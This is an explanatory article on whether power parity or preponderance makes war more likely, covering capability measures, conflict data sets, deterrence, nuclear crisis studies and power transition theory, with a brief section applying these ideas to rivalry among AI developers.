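# Power parity and conflict among states and among AI developers

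## What parity, power and conflict mean

Power parity is a rough equality of power between two actors, usually two states. Its opposite is preponderance, in which one actor is clearly stronger than the other. Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about which condition makes armed conflict more likely. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports that they still have no consensus.

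Scholars have given four main answers to the question of how parity affects conflict between states. The first is that parity discourages war because neither side can expect an easy victory. The second is that parity makes war more likely because both sides can hope to win, whereas a plainly weaker state tends to give way before any fighting. The third is that war depends on how the existing deal between two states compares with what each could gain by force, not on the balance of power alone. The fourth is that the correlation between parity and conflict may be spurious, because a third factor, such as how neighbouring states came into existence, could produce both. Similarly, closely matched companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) might restrain one another, or might take more risks because the lead is within reach.

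Scholars of war disagree partly because they use the same terms differently. Levy (2002) observes in *War and Peace*, a survey of research on the causes of war, that most applications of the rival theories define their key concepts differently.

### Power as resources and power as the chance of winning

"Power" has two common meanings in this literature. It can mean the resources a state has, such as soldiers, factories, money and people, or how likely the state is to get its way in a contest.

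In *Methods of National Power Analysis*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Kitchen (2026) describes two mistakes that come from confusing these meanings with each other or with results. The "exercise fallacy" is judging power by the outcome. The United States failed to achieve its goals in Vietnam, but few people would conclude that it was the less powerful party. The "vehicle fallacy" is treating resources as power itself, even though what guns and money can achieve depends on the encounter in which a state uses them. Kitchen prefers to think of power as a probability, the opportunity to prevail against resistance.

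For questions of war, the relevant probability is a state's chance of winning a fight against a particular opponent. Carroll and Kenkel (2019) built the Dispute Outcome Expectations score around this idea in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, using machine learning to predict the outcomes of past disputes from data on national resources. The online textbook chapter *The Balance of Power and War* describes the score as the probability that country A wins if A and B fight.

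Rivals with equal resources may not have equal chances of winning. One of two equally rich states may be defending mountainous terrain, have better generals, or have more at stake. This matters because the arguments that parity deters leaders from fighting and that it tempts them to fight are both about what leaders expect from a fight, while most statistical tests compare resources.

### From six indicators to a capability ratio

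The standard measure of resources comes from the Correlates of War Project, an academic effort to record wars, disputes and national capabilities from 1816 onwards. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* data set runs to 2022 and has six indicators for each state in each year:

- military expenditure
- military personnel
- iron and steel production
- energy consumption
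- total population
- urban population

The project combines them into the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC score. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017), the codebook for an earlier version, describes the calculation. For each indicator, the project adds up the values of all states in a year to get a world total, then divides each state's value by that total. For example, a state with 300 units of military personnel in a world of 20,000 has a share of 0.015. The state's CINC score is the equally weighted average of its six shares. A state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076 has a score of 0.031, or about 3 percent of the world's capabilities. Where a value is missing, the project averages the remaining shares. About 83 percent of the observations have all six.

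A CINC score is therefore always relative. A state's score can fall even if it grows richer every year, as long as the rest of the world grows faster. The United States in 1945 has the highest score in the data, according to the documentation for *cow_nmc*, a data set in the conflict research software package peacesciencer. The Second World War had devastated several of the other industrial powers by then.

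To measure parity, researchers compare the scores of two states. Suppose that one state has a CINC score of 0.15 and another has 0.05. Dividing the larger by the smaller gives a capability ratio of 3 to 1. Some studies instead report the stronger state's share of the pair's combined capabilities, which here is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.05), or 75 percent. The two figures carry the same information, but perfect equality is 1 on one scale and 50 percent on the other. For other pairs the same arithmetic gives:

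| CINC scores of the two states | Stronger divided by weaker | Stronger state's share of the pair's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.10 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 0.10 and 0.08 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 2.00 | 67% |
| 0.15 and 0.05 | 3.00 | 75% |
| 0.18 and 0.02 | 9.00 | 90% |

The index does not set a cut-off between parity and preponderance. One researcher might call two states equal when the weaker has at least 80 percent of the stronger one's score, which allows a stronger-to-weaker ratio of up to 1.25, while another might accept 50 percent, which allows a ratio of up to 2. A pair with a ratio of 1.6 would be unequal by the first standard and equal by the second, so a claim about parity means little without its cut-off.

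A 75 percent share of the capabilities does not mean a 75 percent chance of victory. The codebook distinguishes material capabilities from power, which it defines as the ability "to exercise and resist influence". Carroll and Kenkel report that the capability ratio predicts who prevails in a dispute barely better than random guessing.

### Equal pairs and balanced systems

Parity is a property of a pair, while a balance of power, as used here, means that no single state in a whole system can dominate the rest. One can exist without the other, as a world of three states shows.

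Suppose state A has 48 percent of all capabilities, B has 42 percent and C has 10 percent. The system is balanced because B and C have 52 percent between them, so A cannot dominate them if they stand together. But only A and B are near parity, since A is 4.8 times as strong as C and B is 4.2 times as strong as C. If the shares are instead 60, 20 and 20, B and C are exactly equal, but the system is not balanced because A is stronger than both combined.

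A finding about pairs of states therefore may not hold for a whole system of states. Even if pairs of equally powerful states fought more often than unequal pairs, a system with balanced power might still have fewer wars than one with a dominant state.

The example of 48, 42 and 10 also depends on B and C being willing to act together. This would be a form of balancing, which means countering a stronger state by building up arms or forming alliances. According to Levy's summary, balance-of-power theorists expect the great powers to balance against any state that threatens to achieve hegemony, or dominance over the system. Balancing does not always produce a balance, meaning an even spread of capabilities, and a balance can arise without any state having aimed at it.

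Polarity is the number of great powers in a system. A unipolar system has one, a bipolar system has two, and a multipolar system has three or more. Counting them requires a rule for who qualifies, and Lind (2024) points out that scholars frequently debate the rise and fall of great powers without naming a threshold. Whether the world of 48, 42 and 10 has two poles or three depends on whether 10 percent is enough to qualify. Polarity also doesn't determine whether there is parity, because two great powers can be far from equal.

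Levy notes that balance-of-power theories are mostly about Europe and treat power as land armies. Theories that one dominant state makes the system safer are usually about the whole globe and treat power as finance, trade and naval strength. Nineteenth-century Britain, with its large navy and small army, could be dominant globally without threatening to conquer the European continent. Levy concludes that both kinds of theory could be correct, each about its own system.

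### Disputes and wars

The unit of observation in most statistical work on parity is the dyad-year, which is a dyad (a pair of states) in a single year. France and Germany in 1900 are one dyad-year, and the same pair in 1901 is another. A hundred states form 4,950 pairs, nearly all of which are at peace in any given year.

Researchers can list each pair of states once a year and record whether a conflict began between them, which makes a non-directed data set. Or they can list each pair twice, with each state in turn as the possible initiator, which makes a directed one. *The Balance of Power and War* reports similar regressions on both kinds of data from 1816 to 2014, and the results seem to conflict. In the directed data, the stronger state is more likely to start a confrontation, and the chapter presents this as support for the view that parity keeps the peace. In the non-directed data,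 pairs with unequal power fight less, which supports the view that parity brings war. The predicted effects are very small in both versions. The results are also compatible, since unequal pairs may seldom fight while their stronger members start most of the fights that do occur.

Definitions of conflict vary too. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* data set records cases in which one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another state's government, forces, property or territory. It does not count economic sanctions or angry speeches. The project's formal definition covers only disputes short of war, but its coders also rate each dispute's level of hostility, and war is the highest level. A University of Alabama codebook (2023) for data on confrontations between pairs of states uses the same kind of scale, with five levels: no military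 action (1), threats of force (2), displays of force such as a mobilization (3), uses of force such as a blockade or an attack (4), and war (5).

The codebook warns against reading these numbers as a ranking of seriousness. It places a nuclear alert at level 3 and a seizure at level 4, although most people would find the alert more frightening.

Sarkees explains in *The COW Typology of War* that the project applies a stricter test to war, requiring sustained combat between organized armed forces and at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. In a war between states, deaths on all sides count toward this total. A state counts as a participant if it loses at least 100 people or commits at least 1,000 armed personnel to active combat. Repeated uses of force can add up to a war even if no single battle reaches the threshold.

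When researchers break a dispute with many participants into pairs, each pair becomes a separate observation. The roughly 300 disputes between 1993 and 2001 become more than 500 when counted by pair.

Studies of parity and "conflict" often mix three outcomes: the start of a dispute, its escalation to war, and the severity of the war. The probability that a pair of states goes to war in a given year is the probability that a dispute starts multiplied by the probability that the dispute escalates to war.

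Suppose equally powerful pairs of states have two disputes every hundred years, and one dispute in ten becomes a war. Unequal pairs have one dispute every hundred years, but one in five becomes a war. Both kinds of pair then fight one war every 500 years. A researcher who counts disputes will conclude that parity is dangerous, one who looks only at disputes already under way will conclude that it is calming, and one who counts wars will find no effect. All three will have read the data correctly, so it helps when a study reports its tests separately, as *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* does for the onset of disputes and for wars between 1816 and 2001.

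The severity of wars can change independently of their frequency. The Correlates of War Project measures severity by battle-related deaths among military personnel, which leaves out civilians; other researchers divide the deaths by population. Over the past five centuries, according to Levy, wars between great powers became less frequent while wars became more severe. Something that makes war rarer does not necessarily make it milder, and two equal states might fight rarely but for a long time.

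### Conflict between AI developers

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Parity between two such companies means a small capability gap, measured by scores on benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do) or by the months the follower would need to catch up. Power can again mean resources, such as computer chips, money and researchers, or expected success, such as the chance of being first to a dominant product. A benchmark score is at best a partial guide to either kind of power.

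Companies have no armies, so the definitions of dispute and war do not apply to them directly. They could come into conflict in four ways, and parity could affect each differently. For example, two equally powerful rivals might cut corners on safety but never sue each other.

One kind of conflict among AI developers is neglecting safety in order to win. A developer shortens its testing, or releases a model whose risks it does not yet understand, because it fears that a competitor will release one first. Much of the harm may fall on the public. Neither company attacks the other, so this would not count as conflict by the standard of a militarized dispute, which requires an act against an opponent. This report includes it because the developer's motive is rivalry.

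Sabotage and theft target a particular competitor. A company, or a government acting on its behalf, might disrupt a competitor's computers or steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and the model runs on. The victim may not notice or may keep quiet, so the public record probably understates how often this happens.

Legal and commercial retaliation is easier to see. It includes suing a competitor, poaching its staff, cutting prices, and refusing to supply it. Much of this is lawful, and some benefits customers. It also takes place under courts that can enforce their judgments, whereas states have no authority above them to settle disputes and enforce agreements, a condition realist scholars call anarchy.

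The remaining kind of conflict is war between the developers' home states, the only kind to which the Correlates of War definitions apply unchanged. Governments would decide whether to go to war, so the relevant pair is the two states. A narrow gap between an American and a Chinese company could contribute to such a war only if their governments treated AI capability as part of national power. A narrow gap between two American companies could not, because both have the same home state.

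## The case that equal power keeps the peace

The argument that parity prevents war starts from what leaders expect to happen if they attack. It has three premises:

1. States attack when they expect to win at an acceptable cost.
2. Equal power makes victory doubtful and fighting long.
3. Doubt about the outcome makes leaders cautious.

If all three are true, neither of two equally powerful states should attack the other. A strong state facing a weak one has much less reason to hold back.

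Suppose two states divide a territory worth 100 and each holds half. War would destroy 10, the winner would take the remaining 90, and the loser would get nothing. At even odds, an attacker can expect 45, which is less than the 50 it already has. With a 75 percent chance of winning, it can expect 67.5, so it would gain by attacking. The result at even odds depends on the even split, because a state that held only 20 would gain by attacking at the same odds. This is why some theorists look at the terms of the bargain instead of the balance of power.

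States sometimes attack without expecting outright victory. Japan's leaders knew in 1941 that American industry was far larger than their own, but they attacked the United States because they thought waiting would leave them worse off. The losses a state will accept in war therefore depend on what it expects from peace.

Equal forces do not always produce a long war either. In May 1940 Germany and the Allies had similar numbers of troops on the western front, yet France fell in six weeks. If striking first brings a large advantage, two equal states may each hope for a quick victory and fear a quick defeat. Levy notes that realists have added the balance between offence and defence to their theories because the distribution of power alone explains too little. He also cites Dan Reiter's finding that states have very rarely gone to war mainly because they feared an imminent attack, with the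 First World War and the 1967 Arab–Israeli War among the few cases. The temptation to strike first seems to be a rare cause of war by itself, but it weakens the link between equality and caution.

### What balance-of-power theorists promised

The traditional claim is broader than the argument about two equal states. *The "Balance of Power" System* (Schroeder, 1975) summarizes it as the view that when several independent states are close together, an equilibrium of power is the best way to prevent violent conflict and protect each state's independence. Governments can reach an equilibrium through a postwar settlement, for example, or through compensation, which entitles the other states to similar gains when one state gains territory.

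Peace and independence can conflict. Russia, Prussia and Austria compensated one another with Polish land in the partitions of 1772 to 1795. The three powers avoided a war among themselves, but Poland ceased to exist. Other states have had to fight to stay independent, as those in the coalitions against Napoleon did.

The phrase "balance of power" makes it hard to tell which of these goals a writer has in mind. Campbell and Burns, in *Balance of Power*, complain that it mixes a description of how power is distributed with a view of how it should be. In *Power and International Relations* (1962), the political scientist Inis Claude found that writers used the phrase for a situation, a policy, a system of relations among states, and a symbol of prudent statecraft. Even as a name for a situation, it could mean equality, any distribution of power, or a surplus in one's own favour, as with a bank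 balance. A government that says it wants a balance of power may therefore want superiority.

Hans Morgenthau, whose *Politics Among Nations* (1948) shaped postwar realism, described the balance of power as a way to keep the international system stable while preserving the independence of its members. But he thought governments would seek superiority even if they sincerely wanted a balance, because none can measure power exactly and each wants a margin of safety in case it has underestimated its rivals. They cannot all have that margin, and trying to get it can produce an arms race. Morgenthau also regarded preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from becoming stronger, as a natural outgrowth of balance-of-power politics. His theory therefore gives little support to the claim that parity by itself brings peace.

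Quincy Wright came closer to that claim in *A Study of War* (1942). He argued that a world of only two states would be very unstable unless they were nearly equal in power or had a border that was hard to cross. In larger systems, though, he thought a balance of power works by convincing every state that if it attacked, the others would form a coalition it could not beat.

This is a different mechanism from parity. Among five equally powerful states, every pair is at parity, but an aggressor that faces the other four is outnumbered four to one. It holds back because it expects to lose, not because the outcome is in doubt. If the other three would stay out, the aggressor faces only its victim, at even odds. Wright's theory therefore depends on whether the coalition would form, which the capability ratio of a single pair doesn't measure.

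Many balance-of-power theorists expected that preventing hegemony would sometimes require war. According to Levy, they argue that balancing almost always prevents hegemony, either because a would-be hegemon expects a coalition and holds back, or because a coalition defeats it after deterrence fails. Their usual examples of would-be hegemons are the Habsburgs under Charles V, France under Louis XIV and Napoleon, and Germany under Wilhelm II and Hitler. All of these rulers fought large wars, and none gained lasting control of Europe. The defeats of Napoleon and Hitler support the theory that balancing helps the great powers survive, but the same wars count against the theory that it keeps the peace.

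Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that balances of power recur even if no state wants one, because states that fail to protect themselves against stronger rivals suffer for it. He expected states to restore a balance after something upset it, which they can do by fighting, but he did not expect any particular balance to last. Waltz later wrote that his theory explains "war's dismal recurrence through the millennia" but not why particular wars occur (quoted in Levy).

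Waltz traces the recurrence of war to anarchy, the absence of a government above states. Levy points out that anarchy has been present almost throughout history, in peaceful decades as well as violent ones, so it cannot explain the difference between them. To explain that difference, Waltz turned to polarity and argued that a system with two great powers is more stable than one with several. That claim does not require the two powers to be equal.

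### Whether doubt makes leaders cautious

The argument for parity has a gap, because equal power means that either side may win a war as well as lose it. Whether even odds deter a leader depends partly on how that leader feels about risk.

The table below uses the earlier example of a territory worth 100 to compare three imaginary leaders. The cautious leader values each outcome at its square root, so gaining the first 50 matters more than gaining the second. The neutral leader values each outcome at its actual worth. The gambler values each outcome at its square, so gaining the second 50 matters more than gaining the first. Each leader attacks if the average value of war is higher than the value of keeping 50.

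| Leader | Value of keeping 50 | Value of war at 50% odds | Value of war at 75% odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.07 | 4.74 | 7.12 |
| Neutral | 50 | 45 | 67.5 |
| Gambler | 2,500 | 4,050 | 6,075 |

The cautious and neutral leaders keep the peace at even odds and attack when their chance of winning is 75 percent, though the cautious leader only just prefers to. The gambler attacks in both cases.

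Bruce Bueno de Mesquita developed this objection in work published in 1981, including his book *The War Trap*. He argued that those who think parity brings peace assume that leaders respond to uncertainty with caution, while preponderance theorists, who think parity brings war, assume that leaders will take risks. Real leaders differ in their attitudes to risk, so he concluded that no single distribution of power should reliably predict either peace or war.

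A defender of parity can reply that equal power can keep the peace even if some leaders don't dislike risk. The risk-neutral leader in the table still keeps the peace, because war destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. The more war destroys, the more a leader has to like gambling before an attack looks worthwhile. A defender can add that most leaders have reason to be cautious, because they could lose their offices, their countries and sometimes their lives.

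This reply is reasonable for the typical leader, but unusual leaders may be the ones who start wars. If one ruler in ten is a gambler, those rulers could account for most of the attacks between equals. Wright's coalition protects better against them because it lowers the attacker's chance of victory instead of relying on the ruler's temperament. In the example, war with a 20 percent chance of winning has an average value of 1,620 on the gambler's scale, less than the 2,500 for peace.

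Even cautious leaders may fight if they misjudge the odds. Suppose the true odds are even, but one government puts its chance of winning at 65 percent and the other puts its own at 60 percent. On these estimates, the first government expects 58.5 from war and the second expects 54. Both figures are higher than 50, so both governments would prefer to fight if they are neutral about risk.

Moul (1985), in *Balances of Power and European Great Power War, 1815–1939*, accepts the traditional view that nobody can measure power precisely, but concludes that parity therefore encourages war. When two states are nearly equal, a small error in measuring their power can change which one a government expects to win. Moul draws on the sociologist Georg Simmel, who observed that exact knowledge of relative strength would best prevent a fight, but that often only fighting can provide it. Moul's evidence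 from the European great powers supports his view for states that geography does not keep apart.

Governments can also underestimate their chances of winning. If two governments put their chances at 40 and 45 percent, both will be more reluctant to fight than the true odds warrant. Realists often assume that leaders plan for the worst, which would make this kind of pessimism common. But as Levy explains, planning for the worst also leads states to build up arms and form alliances that their rivals see as threats. The rivals respond in kind, and the spiral can end in war between states that wanted only security. Scholars call this the security dilemma.

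### Nuclear weapons and the ability to retaliate

Nuclear deterrence does not work through equality, although nuclear weapons seem to best support the argument that doubt about victory keeps the peace. Levy notes that there has arguably been no war between great powers since 1945, the longest such period in five hundred years.

A state has a secure second-strike capability if it can absorb a surprise nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. When two states both have this capability, they are mutually vulnerable because neither can protect itself by striking first. Mutual deterrence requires this vulnerability and some belief that the victim would retaliate, but it does not require arsenals of the same size.

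For example, suppose that one state has 1,000 warheads and its rival has 100, of which 40 are on submarines that the stronger state cannot find. If the stronger state attacked, it would risk 40 nuclear explosions on its own territory. Now suppose instead that each state has 1,000 warheads and keeps them all at a few airfields. Whichever state struck first might destroy the other's entire force. Each government would then have a reason to attack first in a crisis, which makes the equal pair less safe than the unequal one.

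The Cold War fits this distinction. The United States had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but the two arsenals were much closer in size by the late 1970s. The superpowers avoided war with each other in both periods, so equal arsenals were not necessary for peace. This does not prove that nuclear weapons kept the peace, since there were also only two superpowers throughout and neither wanted to repeat the Second World War.

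Scholars who hold the theory of the nuclear revolution go further, arguing that once both sides can retaliate, the nuclear balance has no meaningful effect on how they deal with each other, because more warheads cannot remove the danger. Scholars in the nuclear competition school disagree. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* (Suh, 2022) describes their view that a state with a favourable balance can expect to lose less in a nuclear war, and that this affects both deterrence and the outcomes of crises.

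### Whether nuclear superiority wins crises

Two articles in the January 2013 issue of *International Organization* reached opposite conclusions about whether nuclear advantages help states get their way. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) studied crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. His theory starts from brinkmanship, a contest in which neither side wants nuclear war but both let the risk of it grow until one side backs down. A state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can tolerate more risk, so it should be able to hold out longer.

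Kroenig tested this on 20 crises between 1945 and 2001, including the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 1999 Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan. He divided them into 52 observations, each of how one nuclear state fared against one nuclear opponent, and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win. In a later book chapter, *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, which also uses 52 observations, he reports that superior states were over ten times more likely than inferior ones to achieve their basic goals.

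In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined more than 200 compellent threats from 1918 to 2001 to see whether nuclear weapons help a state compel others. A compellent threat is a demand, backed by the threat of force, that another state change what it is doing, for example by giving up territory. Threats from nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than threats from other states. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing a disputed object, and that using them would harm the attacker so much that the threat is hard to believe.

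Kroenig, Sechser and Fuhrmann then debated their results on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. Part of their disagreement comes from studying different things. Kroenig compares arsenals within pairs of nuclear states, whereas most of the threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data did not involve two nuclear states. In Kroenig's data, a state can also win a crisis by keeping what it already has, but a compellent threat succeeds only if the target gives something up. Both sets of results would make sense if nuclear weapons were useful for defence but of little use for extortion.

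Kroenig's finding also rests on few independent cases. The 52 observations include each pair of opponents in a crisis twice, once from each side, so one state's victory often appears again as its opponent's defeat. The United States and the Soviet Union faced each other in more than half of the crises. For much of that time the United States had the larger arsenal, but it had a larger economy and richer allies too, and 20 crises are too few to separate the effects of these advantages reliably. *Survivability not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, responds to the 2013 articles by stressing an arsenal's ability to survive an attack rather than its relative size.

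Later work has not settled the dispute. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, contrasts the conflicting statistical results with historical case studies, many of which support the older view that superiority brings no significant advantage. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) attributes some of the disagreement to studies that mix crises that work in different ways, which makes the results sensitive to which cases researchers choose and how they code them.

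If nuclear superiority helped states win crises, unequal arsenals could also mean fewer crises, because weaker states might avoid confronting stronger ones. Suh tested whether the nuclear balance affects whether states initiate crises. His results cast doubt on the competition school's claims, and they held up under several measures of the nuclear balance.

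## The case that unequal power keeps the peace

Scholars have made two separate arguments that unequal power keeps the peace. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that a clear hierarchy lets both sides foresee who would win, so the weaker one gives way. The political scientists Organski and Kugler argued in *The War Ledger* (1980) that a major war happens only when a challenger has nearly caught up with the dominant state and is dissatisfied with the order that state leads. Their argument is called power transition theory.

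Blainey's reasoning implies that two equal states are in danger of war whenever a serious dispute comes up, even if both are content with the existing order, because each may expect to win. In power transition theory, by contrast, two such states have little to fight about.

### Agreement about who is stronger

Before a war, governments have conflicting estimates of their strength, and historians have trouble checking them. Blainey therefore looked at how wars ended, when the fighting had just shown who was stronger. He found that in eighteenth-century Europe, wars that ended in deadlock led to short periods of peace, although they should have led to long ones if equality kept the peace. The War of the Austrian Succession ended in 1748 with a treaty that mainly restored the status quo, and the next general war began eight years later. The Peace of Amiens of 1802 left France dominant on the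 continent and Britain at sea, and lasted little more than a year.

By his account, the most decisive general wars of the last three centuries ended in 1815, 1871, 1918 and 1945. Some of Europe's most pronounced periods of peace followed them.

This pattern has exceptions. Germany's defeat in 1918 was decisive, but the peace lasted only 21 years, six years longer than the peace between Britain and France after 1763. After 1815, France's weakness could explain why France did not attack, but not why Britain, Russia, Austria and Prussia stayed at peace with one another. Exhaustion might also explain why peace follows very destructive wars. Blainey measures power by the result of a war, which Kitchen calls the exercise fallacy.

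Blainey's explanation depends on what leaders believe. He wrote, "War is a dispute about the measurement of power." In 1870 France and Prussia were both fairly confident of victory. In what he called "death-watch wars", a new ruler's accession or unrest weakened a kingdom, which kept bargaining as if nothing had changed. Its rivals thought it much weaker and raised their demands.

A clear hierarchy does not remove every disagreement, though. In the earlier example, war over a territory worth 100 would destroy 10. Suppose each government overestimates its chance of winning by ten percentage points. If the true odds are even, both put their chances at 60 percent and expect 54 from war. If the true odds are 80 to 20, the stronger expects 81 and the weaker expects 27. The two expectations add up to 108 in both cases, so no division of the territory can satisfy both sides. The unequal states agree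 about who would probably win but not about how much the weaker one should concede.

Blainey's argument therefore depends on misjudgements being larger near equality. Fogg's master's thesis, *Generalizing Power Transitions as a Cause of War* (2009), cites William Reed's argument that they are, because states know least about each other's relative strength and will when they are nearly equal. The same error in estimating forces could also distort a state's estimate of its chance of winning more when the two sides are equal. Suppose each side's chance of winning is proportional to the square of its forces. If two armies are equal and one government overestimates its own by 10 percent, it puts its chance at about 55 percent instead of 50. If its army is three times as large as the enemy's, the same mistake raises its estimate only from 90 to just under 92 percent.

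According to Blainey, agreement about relative power rarely lasted a generation, even after a decisive war, because memories of the defeat faded, new leaders blamed the old ones for it, and armies reorganized. Organski and Kugler found that defeated states recover their losses in less than two decades, which they called the phoenix factor.

### How a challenger catches up

Balance-of-power theorists usually treat alliances as the main way for a state to change its relative strength. Organski and Kugler thought that growth at home mattered more. In their account, a major war between a dominant state and a challenger develops in four steps:

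1. A populous country industrializes, and its government becomes better at raising taxes and using the country's resources.
2. Its power grows faster than that of the dominant state, which industrialized earlier.
3. It approaches parity and may overtake the dominant state.
4. If it is dissatisfied with the international order, it tries to change that order by force.

Countries go through the first two steps at different times. Organski and Kugler distinguish three stages: potential power, when a country may have a large population but little industry; a transitional stage of rapid growth; and power maturity. A small country can industrialize without threatening the dominant state, while a very large one may overtake it even if its average citizen remains poorer.

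The fourth step is that the newcomer is often dissatisfied with its share of the order's benefits. The dominant state and its supporters set the rules and divided the benefits before the newcomer was strong. They are usually unwilling to give it more than a small part, while it believes that its growing power entitles it to more. But some newcomers are satisfied. The United States overtook Britain economically in the late nineteenth century without a war, and power transition theorists say this was because it largely accepted the order Britain had built.

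Robert Gilpin described a similar process in *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), but paid more attention to the costs of leadership. A dominant state pays to defend its position, and those costs tend to rise while its economic lead shrinks. The distribution of power then no longer matches how territory, status and influence are divided. The dominant state can respond by raising more resources, reducing its commitments or fighting the challenger while the dominant state is still ahead. Gilpin thought a hegemonic war, a war over who leads the system, had usually resolved the mismatch.

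### The test in The War Ledger

Organski and Kugler tested the theory on pairs of contenders, the states strong enough to compete for the leading position, from the 1860s to the 1970s. They divided the period into intervals of about twenty years and measured power by gross national product. Two states counted as equal if the weaker had at least 80 percent of the stronger's output. The wars they wanted to explain were the Franco-Prussian War, the Russo-Japanese War and the two world wars. The test had twenty cases, each of them a pair of contenders in one interval:

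| Power of the two contenders | War | No war |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | 0 | 4 |
| Equal, neither overtaking the other | 0 | 6 |
| Equal, one overtaking the other | 5 | 5 |

All five cases of war were in the overtaking group, but so were five cases of peace. Overtaking therefore looks necessary for major war between contenders, but not sufficient. The test did not measure satisfaction, which is the theory's explanation for why only some of these pairs fought.

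If the five cases of war had been spread at random over the twenty, all five would have landed in the overtaking group about 1.6 percent of the time. Among the sixteen equal pairs alone, this would have happened about 6 percent of the time, so the evidence that overtaking matters more than equality is weaker. Both percentages overstate the evidence because they treat the cases as independent, when the five pairs come from only four wars and at least two of them fought in the same war.

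### Being equal and becoming equal

Parity means that two states have equal power at a given time, while a power transition is a change in their relative power. Two states can stay equal for fifty years without either overtaking the other. A state can also grow from a quarter of its rival's strength to half in a decade and still be far from parity.

Equal power gives both states a reason to think they could win a war now. A shift in power gives the declining state a reason to fight before its position worsens and the rising state a reason to wait. Many scholars trace such preventive wars to a commitment problem, since the rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength.

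Suppose that a dominant state grows by 2 percent a year and a challenger with half its output grows by 5 percent. The challenger reaches 80 percent of the dominant state's output after about 16 years and overtakes it after about 24. By the 80 percent standard, the two remain equal until about year 32. If the challenger grows by 8 percent instead, it overtakes after about 12 years, and the period of equality lasts about 8 years instead of 15. The slower transition is riskier if equality is dangerous, because the period of equality lasts longer, but the faster transition is riskier if leaders fight because their position is changing quickly.

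The great-power test cannot fully separate these explanations because it compares equal pairs with and without overtaking but has no separate group for unequal pairs whose relative power was changing quickly. Fogg studied more than 571,000 observations of pairs of states between 1821 and 2001 and found that war was more likely when relative power shifted faster. He also found that the dissatisfied state did not usually start the wars.

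His second finding bears on a long-standing problem for the theory. Organski and Kugler expected the weaker, dissatisfied challenger to be the likely aggressor, but a state that will be stronger than its rival in ten years has reason to wait. Organski had suggested in 1958 that an impatient challenger might attack before it caught up, while the results in *The War Ledger* pointed to wars after the challenger had overtaken its rival. In *Power Shifts and Problem Shifts*, DiCicco and Levy (1999) reviewed the theory's development and judged most of it progressive, except for its treatment of when these wars begin, who starts them and what drives the states to fight.

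### Regional hierarchies

Very few states compete to lead the world, so the original theory covers very few wars. Douglas Lemke extended it to regional powers, first with Suzanne Werner in a 1996 article and then in *Regions of War and Peace* (2002). In his multiple hierarchy model, each region has a dominant state and a local order that covers matters such as borders and access to resources. A local challenger can fight over that order just as a great power can fight over the global one.

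Lemke placed states in the same hierarchy if they could reach each other with military force. He estimated how much of its strength each state could use against another, given the distance and how far an army could travel in a day over the terrain. In South America, Africa, the Middle East and the Far East, he found that parity and dissatisfaction made war more likely, as they had among the great powers. Africa had fewer wars than this pattern would suggest.

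The extension made the theory easier to test, because Lemke worked out its predictions for regions that Organski and Kugler had not studied. DiCicco and Levy count it among the progressive developments. But the extension requires a sharp boundary between regions, although military reach declines gradually with distance. Fogg points to India and China, which Lemke put in separate hierarchies because the Himalayas lie between them. They fought in 1962, when they were near parity according to research Fogg cites. Fogg's alternative scores every pair of states by their power and proximity instead of sorting states into regions.

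### How researchers measure dissatisfaction

Without a measure of dissatisfaction, nobody can show that the theory is wrong. A historian may conclude that Germany was dissatisfied, since it fought Britain in 1914, and that the United States was satisfied, since it did not fight Britain. This reasoning is circular because it infers the cause from the outcome that the cause is supposed to explain.

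Researchers have looked for prewar evidence of whether a challenger was dissatisfied. Some compare alliances, treating a challenger as satisfied if it has mostly the same allies as the dominant state and dissatisfied if its allies are different. Lemke and Werner used military spending instead, treating a challenger as committed to changing the order if its spending grew unusually fast by its own past standards and faster than the dominant state's.

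Critics find these measures close to circular because a state that expects a war will also arm and look for allies. A finding that dissatisfied states fight may then mean only that states preparing for war are more likely to fight. The measures are not strictly circular, since some states arm or choose different allies and never go to war. Military spending is also a poor guide to motives, because a government that arms out of fear of an attack can spend as much as one that plans to attack.

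A better measure of satisfaction would record what a state gains from the order, such as access to markets or a vote in international institutions, without using signs of coming war. *Power transition theory*, a thesis from the University of the Witwatersrand, describes how satisfaction has been measured as largely ad hoc and proposes separating political from economic dissatisfaction. A rising state might profit from the world's trade rules but resent its lack of influence over security. The theory would then need to explain which kind of dissatisfaction leads to war.

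Most of these measures also assume the dominant state wants to preserve the order. It may want to change the rules too, especially if it thinks they help its rival.

### Allison's sixteen cases

The best-known recent version of the argument is Graham Allison's "Thucydides's Trap". Thucydides wrote that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made their war inevitable, which is a claim about changing power rather than equal power. The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File*, which accompanies Allison's book *Destined for War* (2017), lists sixteen cases from the past five hundred years in which a major rising power threatened to displace a major ruling power. Twelve of them ended in war. Allison used this record to argue that a war between the United States and China was more likely than most people thought.

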